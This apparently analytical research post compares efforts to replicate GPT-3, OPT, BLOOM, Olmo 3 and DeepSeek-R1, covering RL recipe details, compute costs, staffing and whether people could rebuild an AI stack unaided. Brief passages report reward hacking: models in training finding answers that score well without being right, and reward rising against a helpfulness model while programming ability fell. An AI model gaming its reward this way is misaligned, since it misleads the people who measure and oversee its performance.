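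DeepSeek's later disclosures help less with the choice of problems. The revised paper lists 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, with sources and examples. It credits two researchers with the data selection strategy but doesn't explain how they selected problems by difficulty. Even the amount of data is unclear. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 32 problems each, or about 333,000, and DeepSeek calls this 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 problems, far more than the 80,000 in the four categories. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's. A team repeating DeepSeek's run would still have to guess how to choose the problems, which was the most valuable detail for DAPO.

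### Dropping the KL penalty, and going back to PPO

Yu, Hu and Liu and their teams all left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training. The penalty is usually used when a model learns from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human preferences, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness. A reasoning model also has to move far from its starting point, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference copy of the original model.

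DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it very weak, with a weight of 0.001. It also replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, which resets the penalty to zero. DeepSeek had noticed the same problem as the rebuilders, who solved it by removing the reference.

Open-Reasoner-Zero also reached a similar result by a different method, PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. A token's advantage then depends on whether the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the model can learn even from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. The disadvantage is having to train a second network of about the same size as the model.

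PPO has a setting, *λ*, that controls how directly the final reward affects earlier tokens. A token *k* places before the end feels the reward with a weight of *λᵏ*. At the common value of 0.95, the weight for a token 1,000 places back is about 5 × 10⁻²³, and the token has to rely entirely on the critic's predictions. Hu and colleagues set *λ* to 1, which gives the simple rule

$$A_t = R - V_t$$

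where *R* is the final reward and *V* the critic's prediction at token *t*. This was one of their most important findings, and DeepSeek's revised paper supports it. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with *λ* at 0.95 and nearly as well with *λ* at 1. Someone who tried PPO with the default value could easily have concluded that only GRPO works.

### How to check the answers

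DeepSeek gave R1-Zero one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Hu and colleagues rewarded only correctness. Their program looked for the answer between markers, so a badly formatted answer still earned nothing, and the model learned the format quickly. Zeng and colleagues found that strict format rewards can harm pretrained models that are poor at following instructions, because they penalize good reasoning in the wrong format. Leaving out the format reward was therefore another change that worked, and it was probably an improvement for weaker models.

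The rebuilders also had to keep the checking program from rejecting correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used Math-Verify, Hugging Face's public answer checker. Yu and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite each problem so that its answer was a whole number. For example, the answer to one problem was 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the answer has the form *k* − *m*√*n* and the task is to find *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19. A very simple program can check that answer.

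Hu and colleagues also removed proofs and multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs too, because they are hard to verify, but it kept its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each has four to eight options, so a model that guesses can earn the reward 12% to 25% of the time. Removing multiple-choice questions was therefore sensible, but apparently unnecessary.

DeepSeek and the rebuilders agree about reward models. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning problems because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being right. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a branching tree of possible solutions, but gave up on both. Reports of such failures save rebuilders much work. The Shanghai group that tried to reconstruct OpenAI's o1 in 2024 had started with such a tree.

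### When two programs disagree about one model

Most teams use one program to write answers quickly and another to train the model, which creates a problem that the formula doesn't show. DeepSeek, for example, wrote its answers with the public program vLLM and trained in a separate module. Even with the same weights, two such programs give each token slightly different probabilities, as Google's team saw when it checked its copy of Olmo 3. The ratio *ρ* can then differ from 1 before the model has changed.

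Small errors can compound over a long answer. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the writing program did, the ratio between their probabilities for a whole 6,000-token answer would be about 400. If the errors were random in direction, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would typically be within about 8% of 1. Working token by token only reduces the problem.

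Feng Yao and colleagues wrote about this mismatch in an August 2025 article, "Your efficient RL framework secretly brings you off-policy RL training". Off-policy means that the model learns from answers that, strictly speaking, a different model wrote. The article appeared five months after DAPO and the other main rebuilds. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies R1-Zero's kind of training to a trillion-parameter model, cites it. DeepSeek's revised paper describes both programs but gives no correction for the difference between them.

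### Noisy scores and weak baselines

Most of these results are based on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and some on a single attempt at each problem, which can be misleading. Zeng and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% in one run but averaged 24.0% over 32 runs. Liu and colleagues started from the same model and reported 43.3%, which is 13 of the 30 problems. If that score also comes from a single run, its standard error is about nine points, and the average over many runs might be much lower.

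A team also cannot rely on training rewards. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training problems often correlated only weakly with accuracy on held-out ones.

The size of a gain also depends on how well the starting model was doing, and Liu and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the template, the fixed text that surrounds a question. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks:

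| Template | Average before training (%) | Approximate gain if training reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero | 7.9 | 32 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 16 |
| None, only the question | 33.1 | 7 |

Reinforcement learning on suitable problems brought all three versions to about 40%. A team that started with DeepSeek's template could therefore report a gain of 32 points, but most of that gain would only recover points lost by using the template. DeepSeek's template lowered the 7B version's score even more, from 38.2% without a template to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions followed directly by answers.

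Qwen models can also improve without learning much from the practice problems. With Qwen's own template, the 1.5B model did best after training on grade-school word problems, which nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. Some researchers have seen Qwen's mathematics models improve even when the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. In such cases, training probably brings out habits the model already had. A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that a team has found the right recipe, unless the team compares that recipe with a poor one on the same model.

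DAPO did make that kind of comparison. Plain GRPO also benefited from whatever Qwen already knew, and it still ended up 20 points lower.

SimpleRL-Zoo provides the best evidence that the method works on other models too. Mistral-Small-24B went from 0.5% to 13.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, and the share of its answers that checked or revised earlier steps rose from almost nothing to about half. Zeng and colleagues also counted how many problems the model solved at least once in up to 128 attempts. The trained version still led the original by at least 13 points, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems the original rarely could. Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on grade-school math problems but stayed at 0.2% on AIME.

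That pattern suggests that pretraining matters. Liu and colleagues got only a minimal gain from a 3B Llama model until they pretrained it further on mathematical text. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts with 7B and 16B models failed, and it advises others to use larger ones. The rebuilds and another of DeepSeek's experiments show that this advice is too strict. In that experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have learned from o1's reasoning because Alibaba released it before o1 existed. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. A small model can evidently learn to reason this way if it has seen enough mathematics first.

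### The stages between R1-Zero and R1

All five projects reproduced the kind of training used for R1-Zero, but on models with at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion. DeepSeek used several more stages to train R1. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators helped to write and check. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix Chinese and English. It fine-tuned the model again on the 800,000 examples it also used for the distilled models, and finished with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests.

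These stages barely changed the AIME score, which was 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1, but the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 53.6 to 92.3. The last stage needed reward models for helpfulness and safety, since no program can check whether a piece of writing is good. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. When it had trained for longer against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

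## How much time, staff and compute did the rebuilds need?

Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta needed about 11 core staff, 78 days and perhaps $6 million worth of computing to build OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size. OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, but most of that time had passed before Meta's project began, so the gap is a poor measure of how long the work takes. The amount of computing needed is also uncertain, because few teams have published how much they used for preliminary work. Ai2 did for Olmo 3, and the final runs made up less than a fifth of the GPU-hours.

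### Lag, project time and computing time

There are three ways to time a rebuild. The lag is the time from the original's publication to the copy's. The project's duration is the time from the start of work to a finished model. Computing time is how long the final training run would take if the chips never stopped.

For OPT-175B, the three are very different. The lag was 23 months and the project took an estimated 78 days. The final run took 63 days by the calendar, or 56 according to Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper. Meta counted 4.3 × 10²³ operations for the run, and its 992 GPUs reached up to 147 trillion operations a second each, which gives a computing time of

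$$\frac{4.3\times10^{23}}{992\times1.47\times10^{14}}\approx 2.9\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 34\ \text{days}$$

Meta's count is higher than the 3.15 × 10²³ operations that the compute rule gives for GPT-3, probably because Meta's software ran each forward pass twice to save memory, as EleutherAI's did. That would raise the rule's figure to about 4.2 × 10²³. The computing also took somewhat longer than 34 days if the GPUs didn't always run at their best speed. The remaining weeks went mostly to hardware failures and restarts. A team that scheduled the work from the arithmetic alone would have needed nearly twice as long as it expected.

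Ai2 lost less time on the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues report a full speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours. The run used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and then 1,024 GPUs for 35 days, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. It averaged about 80% of full speed, compared with less than two thirds for OPT.

The lag mostly depended on when an organization decided a model was worth building. DeepMind finished Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI's paper appeared. It had already started scaling up language models, and GPT-3 further motivated the work. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, although it had plenty of chips. Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities thinks Google was paying less attention to scaling. Meta finished training OPT in January 2022 but didn't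 publish it until May, which accounts for part of its lag.

The lag looks much shorter for DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face completed the first step of Open-R1 about four months after R1's release, but that step only distilled R1 into a small model that Alibaba had already pretrained. DAPO is a somewhat better comparison. It matched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning result on a 32-billion-parameter model within two months, but it also started from an Alibaba model. None of these projects took a model of R1's size through every stage, so their lags aren't comparable to OPT's and don't show that R1 was easier to rebuild than GPT-3.

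EleutherAI's 19 months are also misleading because the volunteers spent much of that time waiting for GPUs. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 1,830 hours, or 76 days. Someone on the message board 4chan found the run's public progress page more than a week before November 18, 2021, and training ended on January 25, 2022, so the run lasted at least about 76 calendar days. Either the disk crashes caused little delay or the 1,830 hours include it.

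### What GPT-3 and OPT cost

Cottier's estimates for the two projects are below, with 90% confidence intervals for the costs.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 25 | 11 |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

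Core staff are the people who helped produce the model or test it on the main benchmarks, judging by the contributions listed in the papers. Cottier generally allows for an error of 50% either way in these counts.

OPT's final run was about seven times cheaper than GPT-3's, mainly because Meta had better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 GPUs, while Meta used A100s, which can be up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent when Cottier compared them. Public software for large-scale training had also improved. Much of the saving came from waiting two years, so a team that couldn't wait would have paid more.

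The totals are much less certain than the costs of the final runs. Cottier had no records of the preliminary work, so he assumed that a project's total compute is about three times that of its final run, with a range of two to five. The totals in the table are higher than three times the final runs, at 4.1 and 3.5 times, presumably because he combined whole ranges instead of central values.

Cottier's $6 million total for OPT is also hard to reconcile with his estimate that the project took 78 days. If the final run took 63 of those days, Meta had only about 15 days beforehand. Using the same cluster for those 15 days would have added about a quarter to the cost of the final run, for a total of around $2.1 million. To reach $6 million, Meta would have had to do a lot of other computing alongside the final run, after it, or before the date Cottier counts as the start. Either the project took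 longer than 78 days or $6 million is probably too high.

Cottier mistakenly describes the compute for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B as "roughly 3x" GPT-3's. His own figures are 9.3 × 10²² operations for GPT-NeoX-20B and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so GPT-NeoX-20B used slightly under a third as much. The token count in EleutherAI's paper implies a little under a fifth.

### How inexperience raises the price

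Cottier also built a simple model of what a team would have to pay for computing:

$$B=\frac{K\times Q\times P\times D}{U}$$

Here *B* is the budget and *Q* is the number of operations in the final run. *K* is the multiplier for preliminary work, so a team that spends as much on tests and failed runs as on the final run has a *K* of 2. *P* is the rental price per operation if the chips ran at their theoretical peak, *D* is the share of that price the team pays, and *U* is its hardware utilization.

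Suppose four people with two years of relevant experience between them want to retrain GPT-3 on rented A100s. The final run takes 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and renting costs about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations at peak speed. If the GPUs always ran at peak speed, with no discount and no failed attempts, the run would cost about $816,000. This team gets only 30% of peak speed, which raises the cost to $2.7 million. A discount for renting the GPUs for a year lowers it to $1.7 million, and preliminary work multiplies that by five, to about $8.6 million.

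Cottier gives plausible values for two stronger teams as well. Multiplying them out gives these costs:

| Team | Multiplier *K* | Utilization *U* | Share of price paid *D* | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI lab with its own cluster | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Startup with four engineers, each with at least a year's experience | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

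The least experienced team pays nearly nine times as much as the leading lab for the same model. The lab's cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 2.1, and its greater skill, meaning fewer failed attempts and better use of the chips, accounts for a factor of 4.2.

Cottier is 70% confident that the model is broadly right, give or take a factor of two. He acknowledges that utilization doesn't rise steadily with experience. EleutherAI's volunteers, for example, reached 38%, not far below Meta's 47%. The model also leaves out the many more working hours that an inexperienced team would need on top of the extra GPU-hours. *B* includes neither their wages nor the cost of finding people willing to spend a year on the project.

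### How much work comes before the final run?

The multiplier *K* is the most important guess in this model. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least half of a project's compute, and that a team learning to build such a model from scratch might need ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run. EleutherAI spent only about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, which gives a multiplier of 1.5, but that figure leaves out what the volunteers had already learned from training GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

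More recent projects have published measurements. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, so the total was 5.6 times the final runs alone. Two of the three authors also worked on Olmo 3, so they had access to records that outsiders rarely see.

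The share of compute that went to development was 68.5% for pretraining, over 91% for the post-training stages, and highest, at 97.5%, for midtraining and choosing data mixtures, where the team tried many recipes before settling on one. The pretraining share corresponds to a multiplier of about 3.2, very close to Cottier's assumption. Cottier's figure was therefore reasonable for a model like GPT-3, which had only one main training stage, but it is too low for a modern reasoning model.

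Olmo 3 is not unusual in this respect. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies. That implies that total research computing is roughly 4 to 10 times that of the final runs, although the company-wide total includes research that never leads to a model.

The multiplier also depends on how original the model is. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of Moshi, a model from the French lab Kyutai that holds spoken conversations. Kyutai built it in nine months and logged 3,534 training runs for its more innovative parts. The multiplier was about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi and about 40 for the main speech model, which had little precedent. Debugging and failed runs used almost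 14% of the logged compute, and most of the rest went to trying out designs and settings.

Replicators should be able to avoid much of this work, because someone else has already chosen the design. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues for publishing everything so that other labs don't have to repeat Ai2's experiments. This probably saves replicators a lot of work in pretraining, where Google's engineers followed Ai2's recipe and got the same result. The saving is less certain in post-training. Even with its recipe ready, Ai2 had to try four learning rates in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for the first post-training stage of the 32B model.

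### Fifty-six days for Olmo 3

In an unusually detailed timetable, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

Olmo 3's pretraining, midtraining and long-context stage took about 47 days, and post-training took another nine. The team spent two of those nine days training the model to imitate example answers and checking the results. Training on pairs of better and worse answers needed only about 18 hours for a full set of trials, but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one day lost to technical problems. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1.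 At the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would add about $226,000.

The $2.75 million covers only applying a recipe that Ai2 had already developed on smaller models. All the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for both model sizes would cost about $16.7 million at $2 each and take 339 days on 1,024 GPUs. That total excludes 4.9 million hours on older AMD chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer that the team used to generate training examples and select problems.

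The same records show how much work the R1 rebuilders avoided by starting with Qwen models. Pretraining Ai2's 32B model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, or 86% of the final-run total for its reasoning version. The last two stages, which include reinforcement learning, took about 97,000 GPU-hours, still more than 13 times as many as the equivalent stages for the ordinary assistant version. Most of the energy went into generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. The GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for those answers.

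### Small teams with a lot of practice

Two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. Sid Black told Cottier that he had made most of the contributions, and that Stella Biderman came next with less than half as much. The group had already practiced on smaller models such as GPT-J, so this doesn't mean that any two programmers could have done it.

BLOOM had hundreds of contributors, but many of them worked on data, languages, evaluation and ethics, and a far smaller group ran the training. According to Hugging Face, more than half a dozen of its full-time employees worked out how to train the model and saw the run through, with help from Microsoft and Nvidia engineers. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face seems to have been the main contributor. BLOOM's author count therefore greatly overstates how many people a rebuilding team needs to keep a training run going, although someone still has to assemble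 the data.

The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of whom are marked as core contributors. Thirty is nearly three times Cottier's count for OPT, but Ai2's team produced two sizes of model, several versions of each, new datasets for every stage and new evaluation software. Some of the 30 also would not meet Cottier's definition.

Cottier thinks a team needs at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more to replicate GPT-3, including people who can make training efficient and debug it at that scale. He estimates that only the top three to seven AI labs in 2022 had the talent and hardware to do it with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience between them might have managed it.

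Cottier estimates that an average project of this kind spent $1.7 million on labor and about 16 times as much on computing, though his interval for that ratio runs from 3 to 81. He still ranks expertise as the second biggest obstacle, after computing power. A company can rent more GPUs within weeks, but in 2022 few people had trained a model of this size, and most of them already worked for a leading lab.

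### GPT-2 for less than $100

Costs have fallen most clearly for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, retrained it with a compact program called llm.c in 24 hours on eight H100 GPUs, for $672. By January 2026, Karpathy's next project, nanochat, could match GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks in about three hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73.

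Better chips explain only part of this drop. Faster software, better training text and improved designs also helped, and these took years of further research. A team with only the methods of 2019 could not rebuild GPT-2 for $73, even on today's chips. The nanochat model matches GPT-2's ability but is not a close copy, because its design and training data differ.

Better methods have also made it cheaper to match GPT-3's performance. Cottier used DeepMind's Chinchilla results to estimate that the final training run for a smaller model with the same loss as GPT-3 would cost about $290,000 on a developer's own hardware, or $960,000 in the cloud.

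Small models now take little enough compute that people can practice on them. According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest of its Olmicro models takes about a day on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes about a week on 16 such servers, or roughly 21,500 GPU-hours. A trend line through the four smaller models' benchmark averages predicted the largest model's average to within 0.3 points, so lessons from the smaller models apparently apply at least up to that size. Small models may not reveal the instabilities that BigScience encountered only at around 100 billion parameters.

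A university group can also do useful work with little hardware. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch at the University of Waterloo and turned them into rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. They ran most of their experiments on no more than a handful of GPUs. They consider such work good training for students, who have to work out for themselves why a reproduction fell short. They also propose that researchers record the approximate GPU-hours for each step of a published recipe, which would remove much of the guesswork from estimates like Cottier's.

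### When the experienced people leave

A team can lose its ability to build models even when its code stays public. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, EleutherAI's activity fell so much that members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. Connor Leahy left to start Conjecture, an AI safety company. Ben Wang, who wrote the code for GPT-J, and Leo Gao, a co-founder, joined OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the people who had worked on image generation. Each departure made the group less attractive to those who remained, because they wanted to be where the work was happening.

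EleutherAI blames the departures largely on its lack of money. It was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy had also found that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them, and training a large model involves a lot of boring work.

EleutherAI recovered by changing how it worked, which took months and outside money. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn the group into a nonprofit research institute and helped contributors find funding to work there part-time. Stability AI provided support. By December the group had released Pythia, a set of models for studying how training works, but the largest had only about 13 billion parameters. Many of the members who left went on working with language models elsewhere, so their skills weren't lost to the field.

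Ai2 had paid staff and still lost many of its experienced people in 2026. In March, GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", though he added that work on OLMo would continue. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo effort. Six of the ten are among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. Ai2 confirmed the departures but said its mission had not changed.

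Nathan Lambert, another core contributor, left around the start of June. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert writes of "the rebuild" at Ai2 and says the institute still has plenty of resources, but also recalls never getting another big post-training project going after Olmo 3. A project can also run well beyond its computing time. According to the same post, the team had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but it came out in November. The delay gave them the chance to train a bigger model.

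Ai2's staff said it would keep pretraining models from scratch, though so many departures gave outsiders reason to doubt it. In May, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team who had returned as a research lead, listed "scaled pretraining" among the group's plans. Ai2 was also bringing a new cluster online with support from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

On November 30, Ai2 released Olmicro, which it presented as the first of four releases that week, alongside research and web agents and a multimodal model. Ai2 pretrained all five Olmicro models from scratch, the largest on about 5 trillion tokens, and published the whole process. This shows that the institute could still take a model through every stage of pretraining six months after the departures. But the largest Olmicro model needed only about a twelfth of the computation of Olmo 3 32B, so it doesn't show whether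 the present team could repeat the bigger run. The staff who stayed or came back also had Olmo 3's code, data and logs to work from.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "est." marks an estimate or a calculation from published figures, and a dash marks a figure that is missing or does not apply. An H100 does considerably more work in an hour than an A100, so GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent. The cost for GPT-NeoX-20B is what its GPU time would have cost at the undiscounted cloud price in Cottier's model, but the volunteers paid essentially nothing.

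| Case | Lag after the original | Project duration | Final run | Core staff | GPU-hours, final run | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the original | — | 92 days (est.) | — | 25 (est.) | — | $49 million (est.) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Never matched GPT-3 | 19 months | 76 days | Mostly 2 | 176,000 (A100) | $0.8 million (est.) |
| OPT-175B | 23 months | 78 days (est.) | 56–63 days | 11 (est.) | 0.8 million, excluding downtime (A100, est.) | $6 million (est.) |
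| BLOOM | — | At least 9 months (est.) | About 117 days (est.) | More than 6, plus outside engineers | 1.1 million (A100, est.) | — |
| Olmo 3 32B | — | — | 56 days, all stages | 30, for both sizes | 1.2 million (H100) | $16.7 million for both sizes, without data generation (est.) |
| Google's copy of Olmo 3 7B | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Open-R1, first step only | 4 months | 4 months | — | — | — | — |
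| DAPO, 32B model only | 2 months | — | — | — | — | — |

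## Do these cases show that people could rebuild an AI stack without AI help?

These cases show that people could rebuild the stack for a GPT-3-class model without AI help if they can still buy chips, download PyTorch and talk to people who have trained large models. No case tested a team that lacked those things, and none produced a model close to today's leading ones. New evidence of what people can do without AI is also getting scarce, because AI agents can now write much of a training stack.

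The best argument that people could is the number of teams that succeeded. By September 2022, Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities had found 12 GPT-3-like models besides GPT-3. Ten companies or partnerships other than OpenAI had built them, in countries including South Korea, Israel and China. Meta, BigScience and the Tsinghua group all ran into loss divergence. They got past it in different ways, without guidance from the GPT-3 paper on how to handle it.

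These teams had almost no AI help. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests the next few lines of code, entered preview in June 2021, and ChatGPT came out after BLOOM was finished. If some engineers used Copilot, it saved them typing but could not have debugged a training run.

### What the replicators had that a rebuilding team might lack

How much the replicators' advantages weaken this argument depends on what the rebuilders are assumed to have lost. If a single company collapses, a rebuilding team can still use PyTorch and the published papers, as the replicators did. These advantages distort the comparison only if the loss is wider.

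Newer chips made the GPT-3 replications easier than the original project. Meta's A100 GPUs have about 2.5 times the rated speed of OpenAI's V100s. Not counting breakdowns, OPT took 34 days of computing, which would have been about 85 days on the same number of V100s at the same hardware utilization. A team with only older chips would have a harder time than Meta did.

Shared software also makes rebuilding look easier. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used Nvidia's Megatron. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2, said that a high school student with Megatron's code and enough money could do the same. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI would have saved about two months and Meta about two weeks. The projects would surely have taken much longer without Megatron or PyTorch, but all three teams had both, so we can't tell from their projects how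 much longer.

Published settings seem to save little compute. Cottier estimates that knowing all of them cuts the total compute for replicating a GPT-3-like model by about 8%, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. Published ideas matter more. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as possible. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. The research nonprofit METR (2026) attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adapted ideas, and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. A team cut off from the research literature would probably do far worse than these contestants.

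Experienced staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. OPT's first author, Susan Zhang, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the large system behind its game-playing program OpenAI Five. Fortune (2025) reported in July that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had been a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and became the unit's chief scientist. Replications by such teams overstate what people could do from documents alone. It's unclear by how much, since teams don't usually record what they learned from colleagues and friends.

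The GPT-3 replications may understate how well people at a company could rebuild its own model. EleutherAI's volunteers had day jobs and waited months for donated GPUs. The company would have its training data, internal notes and full-time staff.

### Easier targets and missing failures

Replicators are free to stop at an easier target. EleutherAI released a model about one ninth the size of GPT-3, and Hugging Face completed one of its three steps toward DeepSeek-R1. Both results were useful, but they would count as incomplete in a controlled test. The volunteers might also have done more in such a test, since in practice they had less reason to continue once other groups had released large models.

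Unreported failures are probably a bigger problem. Cottier learned of two further unsuccessful attempts to replicate GPT-3 only by talking to Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI. There may have been others that Leahy hadn't heard of.

A record that contains mostly successes can show that a task is possible without showing that a particular team would manage it. Suppose *k* teams try independently and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

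$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If ten teams each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The published record will contain that success, even though any given team would probably fail. If the world has lost one company, one success among many attempts may be enough. But a government that has chosen a single team to rebuild a model needs to know *p*, that team's own chance of success.

The best attempt at rebuilding a system can be misleading if it is the only one a reader sees. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild published biology tools and scored each result as a percentage of the original tool's score. Claude Opus 5 tried three times to rebuild a generator of protein structures from the abstract of the paper describing it, and scored 57.9%, 1.1% and 0%.

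### How much AI helped the later rebuilders

By 2025, replication teams were using AI models to judge answers, rewrite problems and generate training examples. Teams tend to describe these uses because they affect the training data.

There seems to be no public figure for how much of the software behind Open-R1, DAPO or Google's copy of Olmo 3 came from AI tools. So these projects can't be counted as evidence of what people can do unaided, even if their engineers wrote nearly everything themselves.

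The clearest statement about AI help comes from Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 released nanochat, a small and complete system for training and running a chatbot. Gizmodo reported that nanochat has about 8,000 lines of code and quoted Karpathy calling it "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them unhelpful on balance.

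Karpathy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month. When several GPUs train a model together, they have to combine their gradients, and most programs use a standard PyTorch component for this. Karpathy had written his own routine, and the AI models kept trying to put the standard component back. The AI models were more useful for rewriting the tokenizer in Rust, a language he knew less well, because there was already a Python version to test the result against.

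Karpathy wrote nanochat, including everything from the tokenizer to the chat interface, in a little over a month with autocomplete and occasional AI help. This is useful evidence that people could rebuild an AI stack without AI help, but Karpathy is unusually experienced, had built similar programs before, and still relied on PyTorch. The model is also tiny by current standards, so the project didn't involve keeping hundreds of machines running.

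Coding agents soon improved. In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents built on R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini struggled to reproduce records from the NanoGPT speedrun, even with descriptions of the exact code changes. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent had run 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small model. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

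Four of the 77 speedrun records also credit AI agents. METR rates all four ideas as fairly shallow, but so were many recent human ideas. One agent found that the contest's compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

### What agents could build by November 2026

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six parts of the AI stack. The agents had no internet access, only basic starting code, and 4 to 12 hours per task. The paper compared their results with established human-built software on the same hardware. The best agent was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

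| Task | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a language model from scratch | Perplexity on private text (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 (OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron) |
| Prepare a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards | 0.319 | 0.175 (PRISM data mixture) |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 (Miles) |
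| Write software to serve a 320-billion-parameter model | Simulated income per GPU-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 (SGLang) |
| Write a harness, the program that lets a model use tools | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 (Claude Code) |
| Share 16 GPUs among 28 models | Combined score for speed and completion | 0.510 | 0.460 (Dynamo) |

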